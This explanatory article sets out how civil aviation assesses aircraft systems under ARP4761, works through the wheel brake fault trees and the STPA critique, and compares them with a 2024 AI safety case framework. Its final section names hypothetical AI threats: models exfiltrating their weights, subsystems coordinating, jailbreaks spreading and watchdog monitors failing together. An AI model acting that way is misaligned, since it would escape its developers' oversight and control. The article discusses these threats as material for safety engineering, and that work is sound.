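# Aircraft safety assessment under ARP4761 as a source for AI safety cases

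## How civil aviation assesses aircraft systems, and what a safety case is

ARP4761 is a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft systems, such as flight controls, electrical power and wheel brakes. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued it in December 1996 as an Aerospace Recommended Practice (ARP). A manufacturer that follows it works out what each failure could do to the aircraft, sets a limit on how often that may happen, and shows that the design stays within the limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases developed largely in British industry, and researchers have recently begun to write them for advanced AI systems.

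### The guideline and the rule behind it

Aircraft electronics quickly became complicated in the early 1990s, and each manufacturer analysed them in its own way. Eric Peterson, a safety engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told *Aerospace America* that this made it difficult to check whether every aircraft met the same safety objectives. SAE International formed a committee, S-18, in 1992 on the FAA's recommendation. In late 1996 it released two documents from the committee's work: ARP4754, on how to develop aircraft systems, and ARP4761, on how to assess their safety. SAE International's *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996) is 331 pages long, and nearly half of it is a worked example about wheel brakes.

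Manufacturers are not legally required to use ARP4761. They must comply with section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers the equipment and systems of transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with that rule, lists ARP4761 among the documents an applicant may use. The FAA accepts ARP4761's methods as valid "when correctly applied" and will consider others, so a manufacturer could in principle certify an airliner without ARP4761 if it persuaded the FAA that its own method was as good.

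SAE published the revised version, ARP4761A, in December 2023, together with an identical European document, ED-135, from the standards body EUROCAE. Its catalogue entry lists 692 pages (SAE International, 2023), more than twice the length of the original. *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements-tracking software, lists the main changes. The committee added full assessments of the aircraft as a whole, an idea the 1996 text had only introduced. It formally recognised model-based safety analysis, which works out the effects of failures from a computer model of the system, and cascading effects analysis, which follows one failure as it sets off others. It also moved the procedure for deciding how strictly to check each function and component from ARP4754A into ARP4761A.

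SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) does not cover security threats or the assessment of aircraft already in service. The S-18 committee left out security deliberately. Its chair, Mike Noorman, told Aerospace America that the committee prefers to wait for industry consensus on an emerging subject before writing about it.

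### Severity and allowed probability

The unit of the assessment is the failure condition, a state caused by failures or errors that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and requires the more severe ones to be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
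| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
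| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last column gives a fleet average, which is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes and each flies 50,000 hours. Over the fleet's 50 million hours, a failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour has about one chance in twenty of happening. That fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the condition is not expected to occur during the life of the type. The phrase "on the order of" allows some leeway. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA will accept a result up to three times the limit in the two strictest classes. For minor conditions, it asks for no calculation.

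The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, whatever the probability. Designers have to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and arrange the system so that the airplane survives. The FAA treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of one another, so the loss of two pumps that share a power supply may count as one failure. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not occur, but it does not let applicants use probabilities to make that case.

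Both tests can miss a pair of failures if one of the two goes unnoticed. A backup valve might stick and do no harm until the main valve fails months later. The FAA acknowledges in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that the US rules before 2024 did not stop it from certifying an airplane with a hidden fault of this kind. That document amended section 25.1309 from 26 September 2024. The amended rule covers catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that designing out the pair is impractical. The probability that the hidden fault is present must then be no more than 1 in 1,000, and with that fault present, the probability of the remaining failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

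An example in the FAA circular shows why the extra limits matter. One component fails silently four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed by the time of a check is 4 in 1,000. Its partner has a 2.5 in 10 million probability of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The probability that both have failed is therefore one in a billion, which looks acceptable, but the design is still rejected because the probability of the hidden fault alone is four times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking the component every 250 hours would bring it down to that limit.

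### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in connection with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and the FAA retells the reasoning in an appendix to its circular. In the 1960s the regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours. They estimated that about a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to other causes. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours:

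10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This was a ceiling for all catastrophic failure conditions added together, and to check it an applicant would have had to analyse every one and sum the results. The regulators found that impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure went into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. The FAA adopted the same scheme in September 1982, in its first circular on section 25.1309, and the figure has not changed since.

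The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour rests on rough estimates of the accident rate and the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems, and on a round guess at how many ways a system can destroy an airplane. The FAA defends its probability values on the grounds that airplanes designed with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe. It does not treat the values as targets for the accident rate. It also warns that a calculated result of 10⁻⁹ is not enough to show compliance if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. No manufacturer could confirm the figure by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate a system's failure probability from the failure rates of its components, so the result is only as reliable as those rates and the assumptions used to combine them.

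### From hazard list to finished design

The assessment has three main steps and runs alongside the design work. Engineers usually draw it as a V, with the analysis of proposed designs going down the left side and the checking of finished designs going up the right.

The assessment starts with the functional hazard assessment (FHA). Its input is a list of functions, the things the aircraft or system has to do; parts are considered later. For each function, experienced engineers record how it could fail, in which phase of flight, with what effect, and how the crew might respond. They then assign each failure one of the five severity classes. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an airplane toward the ground. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability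 to predict windshear. An analyst can list and grade these without reading any code. Combinations are the difficult part, because several conditions that are each minor or major may together be hazardous or catastrophic.

The FHA produces a table of graded failure conditions, and every later step depends on it. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA point out in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that if the table is wrong, engineers may carefully test and verify a system against the wrong requirements. They also find that ARP4761A specifies what the table should contain and gives examples, but offers very little guidance on how to identify the functions, so two experts can start from different lists of functions.

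In the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), engineers use that table to check whether a proposed design could meet the limits before anyone builds it. The usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would be enough, the branches meet at an OR gate and their probabilities roughly add. If all of them have to happen, the branches meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. For example, two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 one-hour flights will both fail on the same flight about once in ten billion. Analysts then look for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of failures that would cause the event at the top. If a minimal cut set for a catastrophic event has only one member, the design breaks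 the single-failure rule and the engineers have to change it.

The PSSA sets safety requirements for a system's parts, covering how often each may fail, which must be kept physically or electrically apart, and how strictly to check the development of each. In the 2023 version, a preliminary assessment of the whole aircraft comes first. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), this assessment derives requirements from the aircraft-level FHA and passes them down to the PSSA of each system.

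Once the design is finished, the system safety assessment (SSA) checks it against those requirements. The SSA replaces estimated failure rates with better ones, many of which come from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An FMEA works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts with a single part, lists the ways that part can fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the system and the airplane. The SSA ends by stating the class and probability of every failure condition, the grounds for both, and any maintenance checks or crew procedures the result depends on. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the SSAs of all the systems together, because section 25.1309 requires it to consider systems in relation to one another.

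The two methods complement each other. An FMEA typically records only the dominant ways in which a part fails, so it can miss unusual failures. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that happens to stop the monitor meant to detect it from doing so. A fault tree can show analysts where such a failure would matter. A complete part-by-part FMEA is not feasible for modern microchips, so analysts examine functions instead and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions.

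Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree is valid only if the failures are independent. A common cause, meaning one event or mistake that disables several parts assumed to fail independently, can raise the probability of a combined failure from one in ten billion back to one in 100,000. Manufacturers look for common causes by inspecting each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, studying outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tire, and examining supposedly independent parts for a shared weakness in design, manufacture or maintenance.

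### Mistakes that have no failure rate

The probabilities above describe failures, which the FAA distinguishes from errors, meaning mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure, but the component failure rates in the calculations are for hardware in the period after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. Software has no comparable period. A faulty line of code is present in every copy from the day of delivery and does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise. How often it causes harm depends on how often those conditions arise. Developers correct the mistakes they find, and they cannot estimate this frequency for the ones they have not found.

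Exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system could enter or because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers therefore use development assurance, which consists of planned checks on requirements, design and implementation that are stricter where an error could do more harm. Engineers establish that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them. There are five levels of strictness, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Two further documents set out the tasks for each level, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. According to Jama Software, a component can receive a lower level than the function it serves if the manufacturer demonstrates that the component is independent of the others involved.

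Duplication is the standard protection against hardware failure, but it helps much less with software errors. If two flight computers run the same program, they share its errors, and both will go wrong at the same moment. Assessors treat human error similarly to software error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a mistake by a pilot or mechanic, so specialists judge whether the crew would notice a problem and have time to deal with it.

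The resulting proof combines a calculated probability for the hardware with a record of disciplined work for the software. By the FAA's definition, that work should give "an adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected the errors, but this confidence is not quantified.

### The safety case

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, connects the rise of the safety case with two British disasters in 1988, the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and the rail collision at Clapham in London. Both industries had safety standards, but the designers and operators had not demonstrated that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. Until then, regulators had mostly set detailed rules, and an operator could claim to be safe because it complied with them. The standards that followed required an operator to make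 its own argument that its system was safe enough, which a regulator could dispute. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote similar requirements into its standards for ships and for safety-critical software.

Kelly, who worked at the University of York, distinguishes three elements of a safety case: the safety requirements, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. The argument always concerns a particular setting. He remarks that even a house brick is hard to defend as safe without saying what someone will do with it. In the safety cases he reviewed, the argument was the part most often neglected. Some contained hundreds of pages of fault trees or FMEA tables with little explanation of what they were supposed to establish, and he concludes that having a document entitled "Safety Case" does not mean a company has a safety case. The term is still used loosely. For example, Jama Software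 applies it to the collected FHA, PSSA and SSA documents of an aircraft programme, which by Kelly's standard would be evidence without an argument.

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a diagram format meant to make the argument visible. It links a claim to its subclaims, the reasoning between them and the evidence. A community of users maintains the definition, now in its third version, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association. One of Kelly's diagrams concerns the control system of an industrial press, and a single branch of it reduces to three boxes, each supporting the one above:

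- Goal: the control logic is free of faults.
- Sub-goal: the press can close unintentionally, after the point at which it can no longer stop, only if a component fails.
- Solution (the notation's word for evidence): the cut sets of a fault tree.

In the full diagram, a strategy box between the first two boxes explains that the argument will show that each identified software hazard is absent. A reviewer can challenge any link, for example by asking whether the fault tree covers every way the press could close. They can also ask whether the absence of the identified hazards shows that the logic has no faults, or only that it has none of the faults somebody thought of.

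ARP4761 has no equivalent of that top box. It sets out an assessment process, and a manufacturer that completes it has produced the analyses the FAA expects. The committee and the regulator settled beforehand why those analyses, taken together, should show that an airplane is safe, so the applicant does not have to argue it again. Rushby (2015) writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that standards and guidelines essentially specify the evidence to produce, while an assurance case (the broader family to which safety cases belong) adds an explicit argument. He sees this as an advantage for new techniques, because an argument can be fitted to the particular system and changed faster than a guideline. His example of the older approach is airborne software, where developers follow the DO-178C guidelines without an explicitly documented rationale (Rushby, 2016).

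A fixed process is easier to apply consistently, which is why ARP4761 was written, and it draws on decades of experience that no single applicant could gather. It works best when a new system resembles earlier ones. A safety case is harder to write and review, and a well-written argument can still rest on weak evidence. Kelly considers arguments from a good development process generally weaker than arguments from the product itself, which matters for software approved largely through development assurance. In practice, the two approaches overlap. By 2003, engineers had used GSN for the avionics of the Eurofighter and for the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines, which power airliners.

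## The aircraft wheel brake example: from hazard to fault tree

ARP4761 illustrates its method with the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner. In 2011, SAE International published an information report, AIR6110, that follows the design of these brakes through four versions. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues modelled those versions on a computer and generated the fault trees automatically in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015). The team came from Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. Their models give a figure for nearly every step between the hazard and the individual part.

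### Three ways to brake

The airplane carries 300 to 350 passengers and has eight braked wheels, four on each main landing gear. The pilots brake the left gear with a left pedal and the right gear with a right pedal. A sensor on each pedal sends an electrical signal to a computer, the Braking System Control Unit (BSCU). Each pedal also has a mechanical link to the hydraulic valves, which works without the computer.

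| Mode | Source of hydraulic pressure | How the pedals work the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Pump of the "green" circuit | Electrically: the BSCU commands one valve for each wheel |
| Alternate | Pump of the "blue" circuit | Mechanically: the pedals open one valve for each pair of wheels |
| Emergency | Accumulator, a pre-charged store of pressure that feeds the blue circuit | Mechanically, as in alternate mode |

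In all three modes the BSCU can also release a brake briefly to stop a wheel from skidding. The accumulator holds a limited supply, but enough to stop the airplane.

A selector valve connects the brakes to the green circuit while that circuit has pressure, and to the blue circuit when the pressure fails. A monitor in the BSCU checks the unit's commands. If it finds an error, a shutoff valve cuts the green pressure, and the selector valve switches to the blue circuit as it would if the green pump had failed. If the blue pump also fails, the accumulator takes over.

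### From the hazard to a limit

The functional hazard assessment starts from a function, in this case slowing the airplane on the ground. The airplane can lose this function if all wheel braking fails during a landing or a rejected takeoff. AIR6110 requires such a failure to be "extremely remote", the limit of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour that the FAA sets for hazardous failure conditions. The limit applies whether or not the crew receives a warning.

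The same brakes can fail in other ways, and the probability limit for each failure condition depends partly on the phase of flight. If all the brakes come on uncommanded late in the takeoff roll, once the airplane has passed the speed at which the pilots are committed to flying, it may be unable to take off or to stop on the runway. AIR6110 requires that condition to be "extremely improbable", or about 10⁻⁹. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for uncommanded braking that locks all the wheels before that speed.

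### A first design that fails

The first version of the design has one BSCU and one hydraulic circuit, with an accumulator as backup. In the fault tree for the loss of all wheel braking, Bozzano and colleagues found 17 single failures that could cause the event, all of them inside the BSCU. Sixteen are parts that compute commands, each with a failure probability of 9 in a million, and the other is the monitor, at 0.8 in a million. Any one is enough, so they meet at an OR gate and their probabilities add:

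16 × (9 × 10⁻⁶) + 8 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.45 × 10⁻⁴

Simple addition slightly overstates the result, because it double-counts the cases where two parts fail together. With numbers this small, the difference is negligible.

The hydraulic side needs two failures. The brakes lose all pressure if the pump fails and the accumulator also fails to deliver, so these two events meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply:

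(3 × 10⁻⁵) × (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹

A shutoff valve stuck closed, together with the same accumulator failure, adds 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total for the tree is still 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times the limit. A better pump would not noticeably reduce this total, because the pressure failures contribute only about one part in 80,000 of it.

The 17 single failures surprised the team, since the pedals in this design can also open the valves mechanically. The failures came from a design flaw that let a faulty BSCU keep sending commands, including the anti-skid commands that release the brakes. If all eight wheels were skidding, a faulty unit could keep every brake released while the pilot pressed the pedals.

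### How the analysis changes the design

At this point in AIR6110, the preliminary system safety assessment adds two requirements based on experience with aircraft in service. The brakes must have at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure, and they must have two channels of computer control and several modes of operation. The second version therefore has the green and blue circuits and two BSCUs.

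No single failure in the model now removes all braking. The smallest minimal cut sets are six pairs of failures:

- Both pedal sensors fail. Each can fail in two ways, which makes four pairs: 4 × (5 × 10⁻⁶)² = 1 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- The selector valve sticks in the normal position and the green pump fails: 10⁻⁵ × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- The selector valve sticks in the normal position and the shutoff valve sticks closed: 10⁻⁵ × (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

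They add up to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than 200 times below the limit. The pedal sensors are the least obvious entry, because the airplane has two other braking modes that do not need them. If both sensors fail to register that the pedals are pressed, the BSCU computes, correctly for the signals it receives, that no braking is required. Its monitor detects no error, so the green circuit keeps its pressure and the selector valve never switches to the circuit where the mechanical pedals would work.

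Engineers also use the tree in the other direction, to divide a limit among the parts. The fault trees in AIR6110 allow a probability of 2.17 × 10⁻⁴ for the loss of one BSCU. Bozzano and colleagues subtracted the monitor's share and split the rest equally among the unit's other 24 parts, which gives the figure of 9 in a million. They obtained the valve figures in a similar way, and Boeing supplied most of the others. In a real programme, each BSCU part's share would be a requirement for the part to meet, and engineers would later compare it with evidence about the finished hardware in the system safety assessment.

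After a cost study, the designers replaced the two BSCUs with a single two-channel unit, which was cheaper and easier to install and maintain. Simulation then showed that the accumulator was in the wrong place. It sat between the selector valve and the blue brakes, so it could push pressure into the alternate brakes while the normal brakes were in use. The final version moves the accumulator to the other side of the selector valve and adds a signal from the BSCU to the valve, so that the valve switches to blue whenever the computer control is invalid.

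AIR6110 reports the accumulator problem only in the third version. Bozzano and colleagues showed that the second version already had it, and they modelled a corrected second version for comparison.

| Design | Single failures that remove all braking | Pairs | Sets of three | Calculated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit, one BSCU | 17 | 2 | 0 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two circuits, two BSCUs | 0 | 6 | 1,252 | 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
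| The same, with accumulator and selector valve corrected | 0 | 6 | 627 | 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The correction removed half of the sets of three failures. Each BSCU in the model has 25 parts, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 ways for both units to fail through one part each. In the uncorrected design, any of these combined with a shutoff valve stuck open left the brakes connected to a green circuit that had pressure but no commands. The new signal to the selector valve prevents that. The calculated probability of losing the brakes stays the same to three figures, because all the sets of three together contribute only about 0.2 percent of it. An engineer who looked only at that probability would have had no reason to move the misplaced accumulator, but moving it cut the sets of four failures that cause a different hazard, uncommanded braking of all wheels, from 38 to 2.

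For the two-circuit designs, the computer reached its ten-hour time limit before listing every larger set of failures, so 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a lower bound. The missing sets probably add little to this figure, since each needs at least five failures. The model also omits common causes, which is a more serious gap.

### Hidden faults and shared causes

An accumulator does nothing on an ordinary landing, so a fault in it could go unnoticed unless a gauge or an inspection reveals it. The FAA's arithmetic for such latent failures is simple. Suppose a hidden fault is present 1/1,000 of the time, and a second failure, which is dangerous only in combination with it, occurs once in a million flight hours:

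10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The result depends on regular checks. If a part that fails once in a million hours goes unchecked for 50,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about one in twenty. The combined figure then rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

Common causes can do more damage to the calculation. As an illustration with invented numbers, take two channels that each fail once in 10,000 flights. If they are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million:

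10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 1 percent of the failures have a cause that disables both channels at once:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

The pair now fails about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. A third channel of the same kind would lower the chance of all the channels failing independently to 10⁻¹², but it would not lower the chance of a shared failure if the same cause disabled all three.

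The same assumption can be applied to the brakes. Each pedal sensor has a total failure probability of 10⁻⁵, so the loss of both contributes 10⁻¹⁰ if they fail independently. If 1 percent of sensor failures affected both, perhaps because of a bad production batch, the contribution would be 10⁻⁷. That would use up the whole limit for loss of braking, although the design seemed to have a margin of a factor of 200. The 1 percent is hypothetical, but it shows how much of the margin depends on the two sensors failing independently.

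ARP4761 has a name for each of the three checks on independence, and all three apply to the brakes:

- **Zonal safety analysis:** engineers might find the green and blue pipes running side by side in the wheel well.
- **Particular risks analysis:** they would ask whether a burst tire could cut both pipes.
- **Common mode analysis:** they would ask whether the two BSCU channels share software or a supplier, or whether a mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

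The brake design also protects against failures with a shared cause by using different technology in its backup. Two BSCUs with identical software could fail together, as two copies of one AI model might, but the alternate mode lets the pilot brake through a mechanical link. The backup is not fully separate, because the BSCU still sends anti-skid commands to the blue circuit.

### Accidents without a broken part

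Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four colleagues reanalysed the wheel brake example in 2014 using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They concluded that the ARP4761 process had missed hazards, particularly those related to software, human factors and operations.

In STPA, analysts describe the system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, issues commands to the equipment below it and receives feedback. The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018, applies the method to a BSCU with an autobrake, a function that brakes automatically after a landing or when the crew rejects a takeoff. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

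- It is missing: the autobrake does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it.
- It is present when it should not be: the autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff.
- It comes at the wrong time: the autobrake starts too long after touchdown.
- It has the wrong duration: the autobrake stops before the airplane has slowed to taxi speed.

The next step is to work out how each could happen. The autobrake has to recognise a landing or a rejected takeoff, and the handbook suggests using switches that register weight on the wheels and a sensor for the angle of the throttle lever. If the designers wrote a rule that misclassified an unusual but normal takeoff, the unit would apply the brakes even though every part worked as specified. A fault tree built only from part failures would not include that scenario.

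The two methods differ more in the causes they find than in the outcomes they list. AIR6110 includes uncommanded braking late in takeoff and gives it the strictest limit. But Bozzano and colleagues left the autobrake out of their model, so their fault trees for uncommanded braking contain failed sensors, valves and computer parts, and no case in which the autobrake works as designed at the wrong moment.

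*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) summarises the findings of the 2014 comparison. ARP4761 leaves software out of the failure calculations and relies on development assurance for it. It treats the crew mainly as a safeguard against equipment failures and does not include crew errors. Its safety requirements are mostly numerical, whereas STPA produces requirements on what the system must do. In the handbook, for example, the pilots must brake manually if the BSCU malfunctions, so the design has to provide them with information about the malfunction.

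Accident records support the concern about software. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a study for the FAA co-authored by Leveson, reviews accidents in which an error in one system spread to others. In 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight controls used these readings and pitched the airplane abruptly down, and 53 people went to hospital. In such accidents, the systems downstream of the error typically meet their own requirements, but those requirements are incomplete, so checking the software against them would not reveal the problem.

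### The response to the criticism

The most substantial support for STPA comes from a joint evaluation by experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through a standard assessment. They then compared both sets of results with problems that had appeared in service, which neither group of analysts had known about. The participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. All of them judged STPA better at revealing assumptions about human behaviour and automation, and they recommended adding it to safety assessment.

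The comparison with unknown service problems is good evidence that STPA can find things the standard process misses, but the participants' broader judgements are weaker evidence. Thomas is a co-author of both the STPA handbook and the 2014 comparison, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. The group was small, its findings came largely from surveys, and none of the agencies adopted an official position. Nobody applied STPA to a complete certification project. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods, but they said so after the causes of its accidents were known.

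Safety engineers gave the 2014 comparison a mixed reception. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Squair (2014) pointed out that Leveson's team had tested the standard's worked example, which had known problems and did not serve the standard well. A better analyst following ARP4761 might have found more. This defence is limited, because Squair agreed that the standard concentrates on failures. The standard defines the aim of the hazard assessment as identifying "each failure condition".

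Ladkin (2014), a professor at Bielefeld University who replied under the same title, was harsher about the traditional methods. He wrote that fault trees and failure modes and effects analyses miss hazards and have no reliable check for completeness. But he was wary of generalising from one example, and he thought engineers could improve a good deal by adding completeness checks to their existing methods, without learning a new theory of accidents. He also recalled that another researcher, Daniel Jackson, had taken an example from Leveson's book and found problems that STPA had not. A member of Ladkin's group then found more problems that Jackson seemed to have missed.

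STPA would not replace the fault tree under the present rules, because it does not show that a design meets a limit such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Its purpose is to find scenarios that designers can eliminate or control. Thomas and Van Houdt note that the FAA has no guidance for manufacturers who want to base a submission on STPA, and that regulators have not yet defined how far the method can satisfy existing requirements.

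## The 2024 safety case framework of Clymer and co-authors

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, presents a framework for arguing that advanced AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Aircraft manufacturers know in advance which analyses the FAA expects and which limits the results must meet, but AI developers had no such expectations or limits to work from when the paper was published.

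Clymer and co-authors do not cite ARP4761. They cite other material from aviation and spaceflight: a chapter on FMEA in a textbook on aircraft system safety, a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), an accuracy requirement for aircraft navigation, a probability model from the Space Shuttle programme, and the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Some of their steps resemble those in ARP4761, but the wider tradition of safety engineering is enough to explain the resemblance.

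### The six steps

The framework starts from the "macrosystem", meaning all the AI models, other software and people in one deployment. A subsystem is a small group within it, such as one copy of a language model and the "watchdog" models that monitor its output.

| Step | What the developer does | Nearest aircraft counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the macrosystem and the deployment decision | Describes the whole system and its setting, such as access for 1,000 test users through a chat page | The list of functions and flight phases that opens the FHA |
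| 2. Specify unacceptable outcomes | Breaks "no catastrophe" into specific events, such as a model copying its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) off the company's servers | The failure conditions in the FHA |
| 3. Justify deployment assumptions | Supports claims that do not depend on the AI's behaviour, such as that outsiders will not steal the weights | Partly the outside events, crew procedures and maintenance checks that an assessment relies on; none for theft, because ARP4761A leaves out security threats |
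| 4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems | Chooses units small enough to analyse | The division into systems and parts in the PSSA |
| 5. Assess each subsystem | Estimates the chance that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome without help from others | The PSSA and SSA of a single system |
| 6. Assess the macrosystem | Estimates the chance that subsystems cause one together | The assessment of all systems together and the search for common causes; none for deliberate cooperation |

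A list of unacceptable outcomes is looser than an FHA, which gives every failure condition a severity class and therefore a probability limit. Clymer and co-authors suggest that evaluators could grade the risks with a matrix. They reproduce ICAO's as an example, which plots likelihood against severity and marks unacceptable risks in red. For AI, they write that severity might range from 10–100 deaths to "total human disempowerment", with a much lower acceptable probability at the top of the scale.

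The last step includes the danger that AI subsystems will coordinate, which aircraft engineers do not face with aircraft parts. A burst tire may cut two hydraulic pipes at once, but hydraulic circuits cannot coordinate their failures. AI subsystems might all try to copy their weights off the company's servers at the same moment, before the developers could respond, or combine knowledge that no single system has. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions, might also spread from one system to the next like a computer virus.

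### Four kinds of argument

The developer can use four kinds of argument to assess a subsystem. Clymer and co-authors illustrate them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the AI systems could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the systems could not cause one given the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The robber is in jail.
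- **Trustworthiness:** the systems would not cause one even if they could. The robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** AI advisors with a record of sound and honest judgement conclude that the systems are safe. The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.

Clymer and co-authors rate inability and control arguments as potentially strong enough to stand alone. But they expect inability arguments to stop working before AI can do half of a large economy's cognitive work, measured by economic value, because a system that useful would probably have some dangerous abilities. Trustworthiness arguments can cover more capable systems, but for advanced AI they probably need fundamental research first. Deference arguments could in principle cover the most capable systems, provided the developer can show that the advisors are trustworthy.

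Trustworthiness arguments use the idea of redundancy, which Clymer and co-authors explain with a car whose brake cable occasionally snaps. A model will sometimes misbehave, so other models have to act as watchdogs and catch the misbehavior. This protection weakens if the failures have a common cause, as with the two channels of an aircraft's brake computer. Watchdogs that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and one jailbreak may affect both the model and its watchdogs.

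### An inability argument as a tree

Clymer and co-authors recommend writing safety cases in goal structuring notation. The tree below applies their standard inability argument to one of their examples, an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet. A red team is a group that looks for ways to make a system cause harm. Proxy tasks are safe tests of abilities that the harmful plan would require. Fine-tuning is further training, here on human demonstrations of those tasks.

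- **Goal:** the model cannot support itself and spread on the internet, even without restrictions.
  - **Strategy:** show that the model fails at tasks it would need to master first.
    - **Sub-goal 1:** the red team is good enough at finding plans, compared with users and the model itself. *Solution:* a comparison of their skills and resources.
    - **Sub-goal 2:** a model that could carry out any of these plans could also do the proxy tasks, such as opening an account on an online labour marketplace. *Solution:* expert review of each plan.
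    - **Sub-goal 3:** the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. *Solution:* test results.
    - **Sub-goal 4:** fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it. *Solution:* research on when fine-tuning works, much of which nobody has done.
    - **Sub-goal 5:** the model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment. *Solution:* continued testing, and a wide margin between what it can do now and what would be dangerous.

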